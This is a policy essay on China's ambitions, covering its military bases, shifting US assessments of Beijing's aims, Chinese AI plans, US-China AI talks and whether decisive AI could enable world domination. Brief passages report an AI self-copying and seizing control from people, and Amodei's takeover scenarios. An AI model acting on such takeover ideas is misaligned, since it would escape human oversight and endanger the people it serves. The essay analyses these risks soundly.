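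Rachel Vandenbrink, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks Beijing was more likely taking an available opportunity in Laos than meeting a clear military need, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The Lowy Institute's *What to make of China's new air facility in Laos* describes the facility as a modest training center on paper but predicts that any upgrade would alarm governments well beyond the region. Because Laos is landlocked, the site can't help protect tankers or rescue Chinese citizens stranded overseas. It makes most sense as a foothold among China's neighbors, in pursuit of regional primacy.

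### Other places and commercial ports

The Department of War thinks China has probably considered bases in twenty more countries, including Cuba, Angola, Pakistan and Vanuatu. Gabon's president said in March 2025 that Beijing was interested in one on the Gulf of Guinea. A base on the Atlantic would be the most direct sign so far of an interest in worldwide reach. But considering a site takes almost no effort, and hosts are often reluctant. In 2021 the United Arab Emirates halted work on a suspected Chinese military facility near Abu Dhabi after American officials complained. Solomon Islands signed a security agreement with Beijing in 2022 and then promised there would be no base.

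China has much wider access through commercial ports. In *Pier Competitor*, Kardon and Leutert (2022) found that Chinese companies owned or operated terminals at 96 foreign ports in 53 countries. A 2016 Chinese law requires the country's transport companies to help the military resupply abroad, so in peacetime Chinese warships can refuel and rest at many of these terminals. The terminals also let China observe who comes and goes. Kardon and Leutert think the network would be much less useful in a war. A commercial terminal has no missile stores, air defenses or protected fuel, and the host government can close it to a country at war.

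In 2023 AidData ranked Hambantota first among the eight foreign ports most likely to become Chinese naval bases. Of the eight, only Ream has since gained a permanent Chinese military center. These ports fit the aim of protecting trade, but they would also make it easier for China to move toward worldwide military reach if the host countries agreed.

### Warships far from home

China commissioned its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, in November 2025, and the Department of War expects it to have nine by 2035. In June 2025 the two older carriers operated in the Pacific at the same time, and one of them went past the second island chain, the line that runs from Japan through Guam, for the first time. American reinforcements for Taiwan would sail through those waters, so the deployments fit a regional war. Nine carriers seem to be more than that war would require, since Chinese missiles can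 do much of the work from land. Carriers are more useful where China has no missiles or airfields nearby. The planned fleet is therefore better evidence of distant ambitions than the present fleet.

The Chinese naval voyage that caused the most alarm in 2025 was made by a cruiser, a frigate and a supply ship, without a carrier. They sailed down the east coast of Australia in February, and on February 21 they announced live firing in the Tasman Sea with so little warning that airlines had to divert 49 flights. The ships then continued around the continent. They broke no law, and Australian warships regularly sail through the South China Sea.

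The voyage is easiest to explain as pressure on Australia, an American ally whose choices affect the balance of power in Asia. Beijing objects to Australia's agreement to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The three ships were not protecting trade or citizens, and they could not have fought a campaign there, but they showed Australia that distance no longer keeps it out of range.

Other distant missions are more benign. China had more than 1,700 troops on UN peacekeeping missions at the end of 2024, and its hospital ship visited 13 African countries that year. These missions give its forces experience far from home and, in some places, protect Chinese investments. Beijing could run them for decades without wanting to dominate other countries.

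### Compared with the United States

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted at least 128 American overseas bases in at least 51 countries in 2024. Independent researchers who include small sites count about 750. The table compares China's position with the American one and lists, for each item, a development that would point to worldwide reach.

| | China | United States | What would point to worldwide reach |
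|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases | Djibouti; shared sites at Ream and Ban Keun; reportedly an outpost in Tajikistan | At least 128 | Combat aircraft, missile stores and air defenses at sites outside Asia |
| Defense treaties | North Korea | About 50 countries | A promise to fight for a distant partner |
| Aircraft carriers | 3, with non-nuclear engines | 11, all nuclear-powered | Regular patrols in the Indian Ocean or Atlantic |
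| Large supply ships for fleets at sea | About a dozen | About 30 | A fleet of them large enough to support several carrier groups at once |
| Command | No systematic overseas command | Regional commands covering the world | A permanent headquarters for a distant region |

The treaty row is the most informative, because a country can sign a treaty without first building ships. China could have offered Pakistan, Iran or Venezuela a defense pact at any time in the past twenty years but has not. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, China only protested. A country that avoids defense commitments gives up much of what makes foreign governments willing to host its troops.

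The small number of bases is weaker evidence. China had none until nine years ago, and the number depends partly on what other governments will accept, a constraint the Department of War itself names. Base networks can also grow quickly when host governments change their minds. In September 1940 Britain, which was short of ships and afraid of invasion, gave the United States 99-year leases on base sites from Newfoundland to British Guiana, mostly in return for fifty old destroyers. Five years later American forces were using bases on every inhabited continent.

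## How has the US government judged China's intentions?

The Pentagon's estimate that China has considered bases in twenty more countries comes from an annual report that Congress has required since 2000. The US government has judged what China wants in many such public documents. In 2005 officials treated China's aims as an open question. By 2018 they were asserting that China had a global ambition, and since late 2025 they have hardly mentioned its aims in their main strategy documents.

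### An open question

In its 2005 report, the Pentagon wrote that China stood at a "strategic crossroads" and described three paths. China might integrate peacefully, come to dominate an expanding sphere of influence, or turn inward to deal with threats to national unity and the Party's rule. The Pentagon did not say which path was most likely, and in its reports for the rest of the decade it continued to stress that China's course was uncertain.

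In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, gave a speech in New York that shaped the debate for years. In *Whither China*, Zoellick (2005) urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder", a country that works to sustain the international system that made it rich. He meant it as a goal China had yet to meet, though people often remember the phrase as a compliment. He complained about counterfeiting, Beijing's attempts to "lock up" energy supplies, and its presence in Sudan's oil business during the killing in Darfur.

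Zoellick said China did not think its future depended on "overturning the fundamental order of the international system", because its leaders were preoccupied with poverty and modernization at home. He was less sure about its aims in Asia and warned that concerns would grow if China sought "a predominance of power" there. He also predicted that one-party rule could not last, since richer citizens would want a say in their future.

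In *What Does It Take for China to Be a “Responsible Stakeholder”?*, Friedberg credited the speech with reshaping the discussion in the United States and elsewhere. He had recently served on Vice President Dick Cheney's staff, and he later argued that the Party wanted to replace the United States as the dominant power in East Asia. So officials in the same administration could hold quite different views of China while the administration's public statements stayed hopeful.

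### From regional to global ambition

The first Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) called China and Russia "revisionist powers". It said China wanted to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific, reorder the region in its own favor and expand the reach of its state-driven economic model. These aims were mostly regional, and the strategy described Chinese and Russian intentions as "not necessarily fixed". It also rejected the belief that supporting China's rise would liberalize the country. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, called the strategy a historic break with earlier policy.

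According to the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), published a month later, China's military modernization program sought "Indo-Pacific regional hegemony in the near-term" and, in the future, the displacement of the United States "to achieve global preeminence". The government's public claim had grown from regional to global primacy. The Pentagon probably drew a bolder conclusion from the same information, since Washington is unlikely to have learned that much about China in a month. It also attributed the aim to the military program itself, although weapons are a poor guide to intentions.

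The Biden administration continued to judge that China's ambitions were global. In May 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that China was the only country that both wanted to remake the international order and was becoming strong enough to do it. That October the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) repeated the line almost word for word, and added that Beijing wanted a larger sphere of influence in the Indo-Pacific and hoped eventually to be "the world's leading power". Rush Doshi, who argues that China has tried in phases to displace the US-led order, was on the White House staff at the time.

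In some ways the 2022 claims were milder than the earlier ones, since a sphere of influence is less than regional hegemony. On ideology, the White House wrote that Beijing was creating "more permissive conditions for its own authoritarian model", which is close to Jessica Chen Weiss's view that the Party wants a world safe for autocracy. The White House also thought the two countries could coexist peacefully.

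### Silence about aims

The second Trump administration has mostly avoided judging China's intentions. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, released in December 2025, says that China "got rich and powerful" and used this to its advantage. Most of its passages on China concern trade, subsidies and supply chains, and none states Beijing's ultimate aim. The White House does promise to stop "any single competitor nation" from dominating US allies' economies and the region, and it warns that a "potentially hostile power" might charge tolls in the South China Sea.

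The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) followed in January. It described China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century, with some forces able to strike far beyond the western Pacific. But it said Washington did not want to dominate, strangle or humiliate China. It proposed a balance of power and "a decent peace" on terms that China could "accept and live under".

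In proposing a balance of power, the Pentagon seems to assume either that Beijing's aims are limited or that a strong defense can contain larger ones. A government determined to dominate Asia would accept such a balance only as long as it had to. The Pentagon's plans suggest the second assumption. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that the strategy does not mention Taiwan directly, but the defensive line it proposes along the first island chain covers the Taiwan Strait, the Senkakus and the South China Sea.

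The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, is more specific. It repeats the Party's own goal of national rejuvenation by 2049 and states that Chinese leaders have extended the term "core interest" to their claims in the South China Sea, the Senkakus and the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. China's 2025 white paper on national security does not call any of these places a core interest. The Pentagon may know of private statements, or it may have reasoned that any place Beijing claims must fall under "territorial integrity", which is on China's official list of core interests.

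| Date | Document | Aim attributed to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Pentagon report to Congress | Undecided; three possible paths |
| September 2005 | Zoellick's speech | Development at home, within the existing order |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | Displacing the United States in the Indo-Pacific |
| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy | Regional hegemony soon, global preeminence later |
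| October 2022 | National Security Strategy | A larger sphere of influence; becoming the world's leading power |
| December 2025 | National Security Strategy | None stated |
| December 2025 | Pentagon report to Congress | National rejuvenation by 2049 |
| January 2026 | National Defense Strategy | None stated |

### What moved the wording?

China's conduct explains part of the change in Washington's judgment between 2005 and 2017. In those years Beijing took control of Scarborough Shoal, built and armed islands in the Spratlys, and rejected the 2016 arbitration award. But Washington's language changed only after a new president took office in 2017. In February 2015, when dredging in the Spratlys was well under way, the Obama administration published a strategy that welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China".

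The change in 2017 may also have been smaller than it looked. In ChinaFile's *Trump’s National Security Strategy and China*, the Chinese scholar Zha Daojiong doubted that the 2017 description of China was fundamentally different from earlier ones. The Bush administration had written in 2002 that China's pursuit of advanced weapons was an "outdated path". But the 2017 strategy was new in making a definite claim about what China wanted.

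The new line took time to spread through the government. Sutter (2019), in *Trump's China Policy*, describes a hardening that began erratically in 2017 and strengthened over the following year. Brookings (2019) attributes the change in American thinking to China's behavior, Trump's policies, and a wider unease about China becoming a global power. On that account, Americans were reacting to China's growing power as well as to anything they had learned about its aims.

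China's growing capabilities cannot explain why official US claims about its aims were weaker in 2025 and 2026 than before. By the Pentagon's count, China went from a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024, and its navy kept growing. Beijing's behavior did not become milder either. Two months before the White House published its 2025 strategy, Beijing announced rules on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them before the strategy came out.

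A change of party in the White House does not explain the differences well either, since Biden kept most of Trump's wording, and Trump's two administrations made both the strongest claims and the weakest. Elbridge Colby presented both of Trump's defense strategies. According to Air University's *DOD Official*, he told reporters in 2018 that the strategy recognized "the reality of competition". CSIS reports that he said in Seoul in 2026 that the new one was meant to end "needless confrontation". Between the two, Colby wrote a book about stopping China from dominating Asia, so he probably had not come to think its aims were harmless.

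Trump's diplomacy best explains the latest change. The defense strategy came out about two months before he was expected in China, and CSIS thinks its muted language was probably meant to keep his options open. Some former officials were puzzled. In an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a deputy under secretary of defense from Trump's first term called the strategy a significant departure. He wondered whether its criticism of past administrations' "grandiose strategies" also applied to the one he had served.

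### The dispute over the 2017 claims

In "Shaky Foundations", a 2019 article in *Survival*, Alastair Iain Johnston criticized the evidence for the first Trump administration's claims about China. In a second article that year, in *The Washington Quarterly*, he disputed the argument that engagement had failed because China had become a revisionist state. He repeated his point that there are several international orders, and objected that critics of engagement had not considered equally plausible alternative histories, such as one in which Washington tried to isolate China and China behaved worse.

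The White House cited no Chinese text for the central claims of its 2017 National Security Strategy. The claim about China's aims in the Indo-Pacific is the easier to support, since Xi had said in 2014 that the people of Asia should run Asia's affairs. The claim that Beijing wanted to extend its economic model is weaker, since Xi's report to the party congress two months before the strategy had offered Chinese socialism to other countries only as an option.

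One answer to critics like Johnston is that better evidence exists, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *A Global Contest for Power and Influence*, part of a 2020 report to Congress, lists much of it. Jiang Zemin told Chinese diplomats in 1993 that the United States would be China's main adversary for a relatively long time. Hu Jintao used a similar phrase shortly before the financial crisis, and in 2010 he urged officials to make more "offensive moves" when opportunities arose to change the international order. In 2019 Xi warned of a wide-ranging struggle that would last at least until the middle of the century. The commission contrasts these statements with the "win-win" language that Chinese leaders use at summits.

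These are good sources, because they record leaders giving instructions to their own officials. They establish that Beijing saw the relationship as a contest long before Washington said so. They give weaker support to the commission's conclusion that Beijing has "sweeping ambitions for global leadership". In the speeches the commission cites, Hu expected "strategic containment" by outside enemies and advised China to keep a low profile to avoid a "vortex of conflict and confrontation". Leaders who feared a stronger rival might say the same things, whether or not they sought global leadership.

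Other defenders of the harder line point to China's actions. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What?* (2019) lists coercion of neighbors, attempts to weaken American alliances, theft of intellectual property and efforts to silence foreign criticism of China's human rights record. The case for resisting this behavior is strong whatever Beijing's ultimate goal is, so it cannot show that the goal is global.

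Some of the Chinese conduct that influenced the 2017 wording was also ambiguous. The National Interest's *How America's Foreign Policy Establishment Got China Wrong* traces the label "revisionist" partly to the Belt and Road and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain, France and Germany were founding members of the bank and presumably did not think they were helping China overturn the international order.

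### What does secret intelligence add?

Officials who write these documents can read intercepted messages and agents' reports, and the 2018 summary is a public version of a classified strategy. That is a reason to take their claims more seriously than the same claims from an outside scholar, but the public cannot tell which ones rest on secret information. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* says the Biden administration and both Trump administrations limited the detail they released, and describes the latest text as notably partisan.

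Presidents also use strategies to justify their policies to Congress, allies and voters. In 2017 the White House needed to explain why it was abandoning engagement, and the claim that China was determined to displace the United States helped it do so. In 2026 the Pentagon needed to avoid spoiling a summit. Claims that serve such purposes can still be true, but they are weaker evidence.

Intelligence agencies do not make policy, so their assessments are a useful check on the White House's. In February 2023, four months after the Biden strategy, they reported that Xi wanted China to be the preeminent power in East Asia and "a major power on the world stage". That is clearly a smaller ambition than becoming "the world's leading power", the goal the strategy attributed to China. The two can be reconciled if the White House was looking further ahead, but the strategy still expressed more certainty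 about China's global ambition than the intelligence agencies were willing to express publicly.

In their latest threat assessment, from March 2026, US intelligence agencies found no fixed Chinese timeline for taking Taiwan. Secret sources are usually better at revealing plans and preparations than a leader's ultimate aims, but they can fail even on plans. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when it was already preparing to do so.

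In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration declassified its secret 2018 strategic framework for the Indo-Pacific, which officials had written for use inside the government. In it they stated that China aimed to dissolve American alliances in the region, so they were not exaggerating China's regional aims merely to persuade the public. But they listed this under "Assumptions", along with the claim that China sought to dominate artificial intelligence and harness it "in the service of authoritarianism".

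## What has Beijing said it wants from AI?

In 2018, American officials assumed that China sought to dominate AI. They could point to a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, had published on July 20, 2017. Beijing has since issued other texts on AI, some for its own ministries and provinces and some for foreign governments. The domestic texts are better evidence of its aims, because officials need clear instructions to carry out those aims.

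### The 2017 plan

The State Council set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and reach world-leading levels across the field by 2030. DigiChina's full translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), has China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no word for "the", so China could also claim to have met the target if it were one of two or three such centers.

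The targets for industry were more precise. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025. By that figure, China met the 2030 target five years early, although officials decide which businesses count as "core", and a large industry is not necessarily the most inventive.

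In the plan, the State Council called AI a strategic technology around which other major powers were already building national strategies, and said it wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips. On governing society, it expected AI to detect changes in groups' thinking and mood early, and called its role in keeping society stable "irreplaceable". The plan gave less attention to military uses, including support for commanders' decisions.

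The plan was also a response to a commercial boom. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI and mid-sized companies showing off self-driving cars. Because Chinese companies were already competing in AI, the plan looks more like ordinary industrial policy than a secret strategy, although industrial policy does not usually include gauging the public mood, as this plan does.

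### Equal rights for governments

Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing on October 18, 2023, one day after Washington tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips. In *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as a source of "unpredictable risks" and asks countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. The ministry says every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It does not name the United States, but the US chip controls fit that description.

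The initiative applies the principles of the community of common destiny to AI. It calls on countries that supply AI to others to respect the recipients' sovereignty and obey their laws, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. A foreign chatbot that answered Chinese users' questions about Tiananmen could break these rules. The initiative also calls for developing countries to have more say and for AI to stay under human control. It sets no duties for particular governments or companies.

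On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It covers 13 subjects, including computing infrastructure, open-source software, energy use, safety and training for developing countries, but not military AI. In August, the State Council issued opinions on the "AI Plus" campaign, which told the rest of the government how to use AI at home. They call for more than 70 percent of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030, in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council did not explain how officials should measure use, so provinces will probably find it easy to report success.

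The Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 plan call for AI throughout the economy and for officials to seize the "commanding heights" (*zhigaodian*). These heights are industrial *applications* of AI, although the military metaphor sounds like a bid for supremacy. The proposals use more urgent language about supplies, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and basic software, which foreign governments can withhold. The legislature adopted the plan in March 2026, with a target of raising the core digital industries to 12.5 percent of national output by 2030.

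| Text | Targets | Main emphasis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation plan, July 2017 | World-leading levels by 2030 | Research, industry, social stability | Equal access for poorer countries |
| Governance initiative, October 2023 | None | Sovereignty, equal rights, human control | Duties for any particular government or company |
| Governance action plan, July 2025 | None with a date | Infrastructure, open-source software, help for developing countries | Military AI, enforcement |
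| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Use above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | Adoption in industry and public services | Targets for the most capable models |
| Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5 percent of output | Adoption, homegrown chips | A date for general AI |

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a new international body for AI in July 2025, and Xi took up the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The organization will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

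Xi called the organization China's answer to "the call of the Global South" and a milestone in the history of AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and described it as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Four months later, in the Xinhua article *Riding the wave of innovation*, Xiong (2026) presented the organization as a "public good" that Xi had given the world.

Signing is an early step, since governments usually have to ratify a treaty before it takes effect. Xinhua's reports of the signing include no start date, budget or voting rules for the organization, and no power to inspect laboratories or limit dangerous models. The closest precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which had 57 founding members, several of them rich democracies. The AI body has about half as many, and none of the members Xinhua gives as examples is a rich democracy.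 It will be weak at governing AI while the United States, which has most of the leading companies, stays outside.

The new organization could still be useful to Beijing. A permanent office in Shanghai would let Chinese officials write the first drafts of standards and training programs for countries that have no AI industry of their own. That fits poorly with the Foreign Ministry's statement to reporters in September that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also worked through the UN, where in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 sponsors. The new organization gives Beijing a second channel that it does not have to share with Washington.

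### Do officials write about superhuman AI?

On April 28, 2023, the Politburo said that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and guard against its risks. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence", AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking work, or "general-purpose AI", which by then included any large chatbot. Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong* AI the following month. None of the main national plans sets a deadline for AI that surpasses people, or describes such AI as a way to gain power over other states.

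Chinese companies are more open about their AI goals than Beijing is. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called general AI a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. The American government is more open than Beijing about seeking power. The White House's July 2025 AI plan calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The closest Chinese equivalent is a May 2021 speech in which Xi called innovation in science and technology the main battlefield of international strategic competition. He was speaking about technology in general, and he went on to urge Chinese scientists to become self-reliant.

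In December 2021, China submitted a position paper to a UN weapons conference asking countries, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Like its pledge never to seek hegemony, this is weak evidence of its intentions, because China was behind in AI and gave up nothing by asking. But its armed forces expect AI to change how wars are fought, and at the 2022 Party congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

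The domestic plans don't mention a national race toward superhuman AI. This omission is somewhat better evidence of what Beijing wants, because ministries and provinces cannot easily join a race nobody has told them about. But a small, secret program would not need their help. A belief that AI will decide who leads the world could also go unpublished for years, as Xi's view of American decline did.

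Xi has spoken about AI's dangers since at least October 2018, when he told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In both sessions he also urged officials to develop AI faster. He has never suggested in public that China should slow down for safety.

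Some lower-ranking texts are more specific about the dangers. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024 warned that AI might one day gather resources for itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. Beijing must therefore know the argument that very powerful AI might endanger whoever builds it. The Party treats every other kind of security as a support for its own rule, so an AI that officials could not control would be a familiar kind of threat.

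### Catching up or getting ahead?

This record could mean that Beijing wants to end its dependence on foreign suppliers and use AI widely at home, for growth, public services and control. It could instead mean that Beijing wants technological leadership, because the country that supplies the world's AI would gain power over the governments that rely on it.

Public spending on AI mostly favors the first reading. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. The chip fund launched the previous May was almost six times as large, at 344 billion yuan. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (roughly $53 billion) on AI and computing over three years, while Amazon was planning to spend about $100 billion in one year. Spending is an imperfect guide, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less to spend money on.

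Beijing's response when Washington offered it chips is a better test. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying processors that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The pattern has continued. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China could then license, were scarce because the Chinese were building their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". A government that expected a short race to decisive AI would want every chip it could get. Beijing gave up computing power now to be safer from American pressure later. A government planning for long-term leadership might make the same choice, but only if it expected a long contest.

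China's rules for AI companies put political security first. Under measures in force since August 2023, chatbots open to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power. A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse. By March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. Complying takes companies time and money, as one would expect from a Party that ranks control above speed. Yet the measures exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, so they scarcely limit research. Regulators also softened their first draft, which would have required model output to be true and accurate. They were willing to protect the industry where doing so did not threaten the Party.

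China's diplomacy is the best evidence for the second reading, since officials could pursue adoption at home without a headquarters in Shanghai or a claim to speak for the developing world. When the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains in November 2026, China's Foreign Ministry replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it. A government that wanted to be the main supplier would say this, but so would one that feared losing its own supplies. Beijing's support for open-source software is also mixed evidence, because anyone can run a released model, which spreads Chinese influence but makes a decisive lead hard to keep.

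The record therefore fits a government that wants to be among the leaders in AI and independent of American suppliers. It contains little sign of a crash program to get so far ahead that nobody could resist. But Beijing may not have had that option when it published these aims, because it was still trying to catch up. The 2017 plan shows that it is willing to change its goal from "keep pace" to "lead" as soon as the timetable allows.

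### Talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no result. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed under Trump as part of trade negotiations, where the two sides held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent had proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and that the agenda left out chip export controls. Beijing had long objected to the controls, so agreeing to leave them off the agenda was a modest concession.

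During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "AI". The Chinese version calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the two. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing did not adopt it. Despite the American name, neither government had committed to discussing AI that surpasses people.

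Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would let the United States and China share methods of testing models while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Those details matter more than the announcement, because a channel is useful only if the government with the problem will admit it to its main rival.

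Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump told NBC that they agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent claimed the two leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in every major military decision that uses AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

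The Chinese account of the meeting, which Xinhua published that afternoon, mentions neither military decisions nor the alert channel. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Either Xi agreed to a military rule that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent presented a general phrase that Chinese diplomats have used since 2023 as a promise.

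## Would even a security-seeking Party use decisive AI to control the world?

Xi says AI should always stay under human control, which leaves open who would control it and what they would want from it. If the Party's leaders controlled it, and it gave them a lead so large that no other state could resist them, they would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority for "complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis.

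No state has ever held such a lead, and having the best AI would not guarantee it. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, a country that built human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which could sometimes be unworkable. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam or the Taliban and lost to both, so decisive AI has to mean a much bigger advantage than America had in those wars.

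### What each reading predicts

The table shows what the Party would probably do abroad with decisive AI if each of the four aims were its main one.

| Main aim | In Asia | In the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Regime security | Takes Taiwan; otherwise asks neighbors not to shelter its opponents | Pursues critics and exiles; cares little how others govern |
| Regional primacy | Makes American forces leave; expects a say in neighbors' weapons and alliances | Trades much as before; keeps rivals from returning to Asia |
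| Global preeminence | Much the same as primacy | Gets its way on the rules and alliances it cares about; avoids the work of governing |
| Global hegemony | Treats Asia as one part of a worldwide system | Writes the main rules and enforces them on governments that refuse |

The four readings imply nearly the same outcome inside China, because a Party with any of these aims would use AI to make its rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on people who might disobey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the armies ordered into Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. Other commanders obeyed, but a leader whose soldiers and police were machines would not have to worry about such a refusal. Even on the mildest reading, decisive AI could therefore leave 1.4 billion people with no realistic way to change their government.

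### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, thinks the danger would extend to everyone else. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. If one country's military owned this and no other country had an equivalent, he thinks a contest with other countries would be like a war between humans and mice.

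He then ranks those that might use such AI to seize power, putting the Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, including his own. He says the Party has "hands down the clearest path" to a totalitarian state run with AI, and he fears that a government with that much power at home and a large enough lead over other countries could create a worldwide dictatorship.

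Amodei looks for three things: access to the best AI, existing political power and a history of repression. He argues from what the Party can do and what kind of regime it runs, not from what it has said about its aims abroad, so his case doesn't depend on slogans and translations that analysts dispute. But repression at home is a poor guide to aggression abroad. Burma's generals ruled harshly after 1962 and mostly kept to themselves, while Britain and France had elected parliaments when they conquered much of Africa. Amodei needs another step to get from the Party's treatment of Uyghurs to its treatment of Brazil, and he mostly supplies it by pointing out how defenseless Brazil would be.

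Amodei considers two reasons why a lead in AI might not let one country control the world. The first is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks might fail if AI could find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without creating an obvious moment to retaliate. The second is that defenses will improve along with attacks, but he answers that only a country with comparably powerful AI could build those defenses. Since each generation of AI can help design the next, a country that fell behind might never catch up. Amodei admits he isn't certain about any of this, and his argument about deterrence shows only that a decisive lead is possible, not that it is likely.

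Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes a narrower claim and compares two futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models make repression easier. Anthropic cites the Party's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, its hacking of foreign companies, and the Chinese military's use of models from the company DeepSeek to coordinate drone swarms. It also warns that a Chinese lead could give Beijing first access to tools for breaking into American infrastructure.

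The worse future in *2028* is bad, but it falls far short of one government ruling the world. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. That objection is hard to reconcile with the runaway lead Amodei describes, and his essay has more on whether the Party would control the world.

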